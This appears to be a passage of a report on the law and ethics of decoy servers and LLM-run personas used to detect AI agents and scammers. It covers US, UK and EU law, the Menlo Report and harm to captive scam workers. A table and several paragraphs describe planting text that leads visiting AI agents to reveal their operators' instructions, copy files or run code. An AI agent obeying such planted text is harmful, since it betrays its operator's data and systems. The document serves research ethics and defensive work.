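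In the United States, breaking a platform's terms is unlikely to be a crime by itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the law, partly because it could have made it a crime to use a false name on Facebook. The court left open whether a contract can ever set the limits of access. Returning after a platform has expressly refused access is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A research team can avoid the problem by getting the platform's permission, but if the platform refuses, the team is worse off than if it hadn't asked.

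A persona should also have an invented name and face. California's SB 1111, another law signed in 2026, gives people remedies against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness and applies impersonation law to some uses of those copies. Burstein warns that fake passwords or card numbers carrying a real bank's name could infringe its trademark. An invented bank avoids this, but a careful attacker may notice that it doesn't exist.

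### When a visitor uses the decoy against others

Burstein thinks that a researcher whose decoy accidentally lets an attack through is unlikely to be guilty under the CFAA, because the offence of spreading harmful code requires intent to cause damage. A researcher takes a greater legal risk by knowingly letting the decoy take part in an attack, for example by letting it obey a command to flood a victim with traffic.

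A victim might also sue for negligence. When Burstein wrote, nobody had brought such a case over the isolated test networks on which researchers run malicious software, and it was unclear whether their operators owed other internet users a duty of care. Precautions would help the defence. According to CSO Magazine (2003), the Honeynet Project used a firewall rule that allowed five or ten outgoing connections an hour, enough to avoid suspicion but too few for most serious attacks. This limit is less suitable for an agent, which may need only one connection to do serious damage once it has found a working password. A team might do better to block all outgoing traffic and accept that some visitors will notice.

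Intruders can also store illegal material on a decoy. Knowingly possessing child sexual abuse images is a federal crime in the United States, with only a narrow defence for someone who finds fewer than three images, reports them and destroys them. Burstein advises researchers who find any to contact a lawyer immediately.

Decoys that pose as model servers raise a newer problem because they receive requests from agents attacking real targets. A decoy that answers with a capable LLM may help those attacks succeed. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to assist a crime while believing it will happen, with a defence for people who acted reasonably. A team would have a much stronger defence if it returned harmless, plausible answers and warned the targets named in the requests.

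### Observing a visitor and hacking back

The owner of a decoy can usually record what reaches it. Running code on the visitor's machine is hacking back, and being attacked first is not a general defence.

Burstein illustrates the difference with a botnet, hijacked computers controlled through a central server. A researcher who exploits a flaw to shut down that server may violate the CFAA, whatever the server's purpose. The case is less clear if the researcher's own infected machine sends a message that crashes the server, because the botnet's operator chose that channel and arguably agreed to receive messages through it. Leaving fake credentials for the operator to take is safer than either, because the researcher acts only on his own machine.

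The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly sending a program or command that intentionally causes damage. Unauthorized access can be an offence even without damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act exempts lawful police activity and lets victims sue. Such a victim could, in principle, be an innocent company whose hijacked server the attacker was using.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage, and the offence has no exception for computers that belong to criminals.

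AI agents complicate this because a decoy can affect them with words alone.

| What the decoy does | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Records requests and commands | Low, if the recording itself is lawful |
| Requires a form before handing over the bait | Low |
| Asks the agent for its operator's private instructions | Unclear |
| Gets the agent to copy files from its operator's machine | High |
| Gets the agent to run code that gives the researcher access | High |

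An operator who sends an agent to a server has arguably accepted that it will read and answer what it finds there, which would protect a researcher who plants a form or a question. It is much harder to argue that the operator agreed to hand over files. A researcher who plants an instruction to send them wrote the instruction and intended the result, so it is probably no defense that the operator's own agent carried it out. Requests for the agent's private instructions fall between these cases, because the instructions are data on someone else's system but the agent sends them in an ordinary reply.

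Some research decoys from 2026 try to gain access to the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they can amount to hacking back. Their own traps only observe what the agent sends. Access to the attacker's machine could identify an operator far better than a log could, but a university can't responsibly base a measurement programme on it.

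British researchers may get some protection. In February 2026 a minister, asked about threat intelligence researchers, said the government was still reviewing the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). By May the government had included reform in its National Security Bill, The Record reports. The planned defence would protect people who find and share security flaws if they meet certain safeguards, according to Computer Weekly. Jen Ellis, an adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Even a generous version wouldn't obviously cover a decoy's owner who breaks into a visitor's machine, because the owner isn't trying to find and report a flaw.

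### A European university and a suspected agent

Suppose researchers at a public university in the EU open an account on a Californian social network for Marta, a fictional retired teacher, and have an LLM write her messages. They want to know how many of the strangers who contact her are AI agents.

Before launch, the team records its research purpose in writing so it can rely on the AI Act's exclusion. It assesses the data protection risks, chooses a legal basis and agrees with its data protection officer on how to handle the duty to inform. It also downloads an open model and runs it on the university's own computers. Chatterbox used Chinese models, but sending a stranger's messages to a company in China would be an international transfer of personal data, which the GDPR allows only with safeguards that are difficult to arrange there.

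The network's terms forbid fake accounts. The team asks for permission, and the network agrees on the condition that Marta never contacts anyone first. That condition also makes it harder for a scammer to argue that she encouraged him.

A stranger messages Marta, a honeypot persona, and four of the team's other personas. All five ask him different questions within a minute, and he answers each one sensibly in about a second. The team suspects he is an AI agent but still treats the messages as personal data because a person may be supervising the agent. He asks whether Marta is a bot, and she denies it, as the research exclusion allows. Federal wiretap law lets the team record the chat because Marta's operators are a party to it. When he suggests a phone call, Marta declines because he might be in California, where the team would need his consent to record it.

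On the ninth day he sends a link to an investment site, then a message that his software seems to have sent by mistake, containing the password for the site's control panel. The team may open the public page, as any victim could. The panel might show who runs the operation and how many other victims there are, but the team doesn't use the password because logging in could be unauthorised access under several countries' laws. The team reports the site and the payment account to the network and the bank, sharing only the data they need.

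The police then ask the team to keep Marta talking for another month and to find out where the operator lives. If the team agrees, it can no longer rely on being a private observer. The police would need whatever authorisation national law requires, and Marta could lawfully keep silent about being an AI only under the exception for criminal investigations. Marta's questions would also have to avoid pushing the operator into new offences, because the European Court of Human Rights held in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998) that a conviction for a crime incited by police was unfair. The team should exclude the extra month from its measurements, since the police chose which conversation would continue.

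## Ethical limits

Marta's team could obey all these laws and still hurt somebody. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out four ethical principles for research on computers and networks. It takes three from the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American guide for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth on law and the public interest.

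| Principle | What researchers should do | Difficulty for a conversational honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent and protect people who can't decide freely | Visitors don't know they are in a study, and some scammers are captives |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh risks against benefits | Future victims get the benefits, while whoever writes to the decoy bears the risks |
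| Justice | Choose subjects fairly and spread the burdens | Reviewers choose whom to engage with very little information |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, be open about methods and answer for the results | Openness can give the decoy away |

EPIC (2012), a US privacy group, objected that the principles were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. At American universities, the practical check is a review board, which can waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm subjects' rights or welfare, the study couldn't practicably be done without it, and subjects get an explanation afterwards where appropriate. Chatterbox's board granted a waiver on these terms.

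Researchers may be too quick to assume that a study is impracticable without deception. Dittrich (2012), in *The Ethics of Social Honeypots*, describes a mock board review of a fictional study that would have used deception to build a social network of more than a million users. A Microsoft researcher then told him that Facebook already offered researchers data that would have made the deception unnecessary. A team that wants to count AI agents should first ask platforms and model providers for relevant data from their records, although these companies may refuse.

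### A lonely stranger

Spokoyny and colleagues realized that harmless people might write to their personas, and much of Chatterbox's protocol is meant to protect those people. For example, a recently widowed man on Truth Social might tell a persona that her posts are interesting, and the scammer who approached Jason started the conversation in almost the same way.

The personas never message anyone first, which protects most people but not the widower, who messaged one himself. He may have felt invited, because the personas automatically followed accounts that the platform suggested.

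A person approves the first ten exchanges and permanently ends any conversation that doesn't clearly resemble a scam. This should catch people who contacted the persona by mistake. But a harmless person, such as a widower, might flatter the persona, ask about her family, send a photo and suggest moving to WhatsApp, just as a scammer would. Scammers usually give the payment details that would distinguish them much later, if at all, when the software can send most replies without review. Spokoyny and colleagues expect mistakes to be rare, but if 1% of the 568 accounts they engaged belonged to harmless people, that would be about six people.

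Chatterbox also stops writing when the other person does. This protects someone who loses interest, but not someone who becomes attached. The rule also fits poorly with the model's instructions to act lonely and trusting and to re-engage a person whose attention waned. The two are compatible if the model tried to revive interest only when replying to a message, but the persona would still seem to the widower to want him to stay.

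The team removes phone numbers, account names and other contact details from its transcripts. The widower's friends might still recognize him from his wife's illness and the name of his town, so it would be safer to delete the whole conversation once somebody realizes he is harmless.

People can become attached quickly. After a week of chatting with the LLM in the study by Gressel and colleagues, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The volunteer had agreed to take part, learned the truth at the end and could have the data deleted. The researchers had screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic alerts for signs of anxiety or self-harm, and had a person read the chats twice a day. They limited the study to seven days, partly because of the risk of attachment, whereas Chatterbox's longest conversation lasted 46 days. Operators of a chat decoy could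 easily adopt the alerts and regular reading.

The team must also decide whether to tell the widower why the conversation is ending. *The Menlo Report* allows researchers to argue against explaining a deception if learning of it would hurt the person more than the deception itself. Saying nothing is probably kinder after two or three messages, but after two weeks he is likely to be hurt either way, and telling him the truth at least lets him ask the team to delete his messages.

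Counting AI agents requires much less deception than studying fraud. A team counting agents can test everyone at the third reply and then stop, while a team studying fraud may have to keep a stranger talking for weeks to get payment details.

### Scammers who are captives

*A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations in South-East Asia. Recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. The problem has since spread or become more visible. In July, the UN migration agency warned of a dramatic increase in forced scam work in Asia, with victims from more than 80 countries (Farge, 2026, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging*). *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a UN report that also mentions such operations in Africa,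 Latin America and South Asia.

All 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed had suffered or witnessed mistreatment amounting to torture. A Sri Lankan survivor said that guards held people in water for hours if they missed their monthly targets. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. The sample is too small to show how common each punishment is, but insiders also told Gressel and colleagues about violence over missed quotas.

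A scam worker who spends days on a fake victim might be beaten for missing a target. This is an inference, because OHCHR documents such punishments but no case in which a decoy caused one. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that forced labourers do much of this scam work, but they don't discuss in their ethics statement how a decoy might harm these workers.

Chatterbox probably took little time from most scammers. They sent it 21,096 messages, which at a minute each is about 350 hours, or less than 40 minutes for each account the team engaged. Many workers in the compounds have shifts of 16 hours or more. But one conversation reached 487 messages, and false hope may harm a worker more than lost time does if he has told his team leader that a victim is about to invest.

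Researchers can reply that the worker could have met his target only by defrauding somebody else, and that the people who beat him are responsible for it. This is a good reason not to leave scammers alone, but it doesn't justify wasting their time once researchers have the data they need. Jason's chat, for example, continued for 16 days after the scammer pushed the trading app. The extra days may have revealed more tactics, but a team that only wanted to know whether the scammer was an AI would rarely need them.

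Exposure can also harm captives. According to OHCHR, police arrested some survivors after their release, and others faced prosecution at home. Charities in Thailand helped 34 such people, some of whom had spent years in detention. A court cleared eight of them in July 2025. Under the non-punishment principle in international guidelines and a South-East Asian treaty, states should not punish trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked, but states don't always follow it.

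Some syndicates also force workers to open bank accounts in their own names. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over such an account after her rescue. An account that a scambaiter obtains may therefore lead police to a captive instead of a boss. Chatterbox avoided this risk by not trying to identify any scammer. But if nobody reports an account, it can keep receiving victims' money. A reasonable compromise is to report it to the bank, warn that its owner may be a trafficking victim, and keep the owner's name out of publications.

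A captive may also ask the persona for help. A well-meant reply could be dangerous, because managers watch workers' screens and punish failed escapes. In one case, a Vietnamese woman was beaten, tasered and locked up without food for seven days. The team should agree on a response with an anti-trafficking organisation before the decoy goes online.

Researchers usually can't tell from the messages whether a scammer is a captive, so they should plan for the possibility that any of them is. Some scammers are free to leave. A few of those who wrote to Chatterbox used a Nigerian codeword and may have had no connection with a scam compound.

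### Scambaiting for an audience

Scambaiters who perform for an audience have an incentive to humiliate people. On the scambaiting forum 419 Eater, members displayed "trophies", photographs of scammers, many of them African, whom they had persuaded to pose with degrading signs or absurd objects. Some scambaiters also sent scammers on long journeys to collect money that didn't exist. The media scholar Lisa Nakamura criticised the trophy pictures in 2014 as a form of racial violence.

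Researchers deceive scammers too, but they don't need to degrade anyone to learn how a scam works, and a review board can stop a study that does. They also have no reason to publish a scammer's face or voice. A scammer held captive who appears in a popular video could be punished by his bosses and later recognized at home.

Researchers can still be prejudiced about whom they suspect. If Chatterbox's reviewers, who could see usernames and pictures, were quicker to suspect people with Nigerian names, the decoy would deceive more harmless Nigerians and the sample would exaggerate how many scammers were Nigerian. Hiding names and pictures until a reviewer has judged the message would reduce this risk.

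### Before anyone knows who is there

Unlike ordinary scambaiters, researchers who run a decoy for AI agents don't know at the start whether there is a person on the other side, and finding out is often the purpose of the study. Protections for human subjects therefore have to apply from the first message.

*The Menlo Report* shifts attention from whether research has human subjects to whether it could harm humans. One of its examples is malicious software that controls other people's computers. An AI agent raises the same concern because, even if no person reads the decoy's messages, the agent may be running on a company's hijacked account or doing a task for someone who doesn't know it is talking to a decoy.

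Treating a person as an agent is a much more serious mistake than the reverse, because nobody may notice that the person is in distress, whereas treating an agent as a person wastes some reviewers' time. When agents are rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more people than agents, so dropping the protections for everyone it flags could mostly affect people. A person can also take over from an agent halfway through a chat.

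Researchers should use only tests that would be acceptable if the recipient were a person. A puzzle about committees is harmless, but telling a visitor that the persona has taken an overdose, to see whether the reply sounds human, could be cruel.

*The Menlo Report* says that many computer researchers believe they aren't studying human subjects and never contact a review board. A team that questions intruders through a fake server should contact one and explain the technical risks, because the board may lack the expertise to recognize them.

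Once the team has strong evidence that software is running the whole exchange, it can drop the distress alerts and ask the same question fifty times. The team still has to protect the agent's operator and anyone whose data the agent carries.

### People who never contacted the decoy

An agent can bring in data about people who never interacted with the researchers. If the criminal memory that agents sent to Amazon's decoys included stolen records, a leak from the decoys could harm the victims of those thefts again.

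Photographs carry a similar risk. Nearly half of the images that scammers sent Chatterbox were selfies. The person pictured may not be involved in the scam, since syndicates buy other people's identity documents to set up profiles. A researcher who published such a picture as a scammer's face could ruin an innocent person's reputation.

If an agent reveals a working password or its next target, the researchers should warn the organisation concerned, even if the warning exposes the decoy. *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of contacts in advance and notifying service providers when reaching everyone affected is impractical. Researchers should destroy sensitive records once they no longer need them.

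Scammers could also train a model on honeypot transcripts, which may contain thousands of messages from working scammers along with a plausible victim's replies. The software that plays the victim might be even more useful to them, because a scam agent could practise on it repeatedly. Newcomers could gain much more from both than large syndicates, which already have playbooks and conversations with real victims.

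### Openness and secrecy

The main argument for publishing a decoy's methods is that others can then find mistakes. Palisade published the average response time of its first confirmed AI agent, so outsiders could notice how much the confirmation depended on the exact time limit. Spokoyny and colleagues published both the promise that Chatterbox would not revive a silent contact and its instruction to re-engage, so readers can see the tension between them.

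But scammers can also learn from their paper how to recognize a Chatterbox persona, for example by its insistence on WhatsApp and the stock introduction it sends there. An operator could add these clues to an agent's instructions, which worked well for Rouxii. *The Menlo Report* calls for transparent methods but also warns that criminals use published research.

Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and prompts, the scammers' playbook and the interview transcripts, but released the simulated conversations and the code for testing safety filters. Others can therefore repeat the filter test, but they can't check the interviews or rebuild the agent that won volunteers' trust. The paper does quote some lines from the playbook, as well as the one-sentence instruction that made models deny being AIs. A scammer could easily have written either, so printing them probably did little harm.

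For a measurement programme, the best compromise is to publish different things at different times.

| Material | When to release it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of visitors, tests and detections, with error rates | In every report |
| Detection rule | A digital fingerprint at the start, the full rule at the end |
| Planted text, personas and addresses | After the decoys retire |
| Transcripts | To vetted researchers, after removing personal data |
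| Software that plays the victim | To vetted researchers, if at all |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If a team publishes the fingerprint of its detection rule before collecting data, anyone can later check whether the rule has changed. A published fingerprint would have shown whether Palisade changed its rule between its February and December lists.

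Delayed publication works less well for a panel that keeps the same bait for years, because the team can't reveal the bait until the panel closes. The team could instead let outside auditors, bound by a confidentiality agreement, inspect the decoys and send test visitors to them. Other researchers would have to trust the auditors in the meantime, but that is better than trusting only the team that produced the count.
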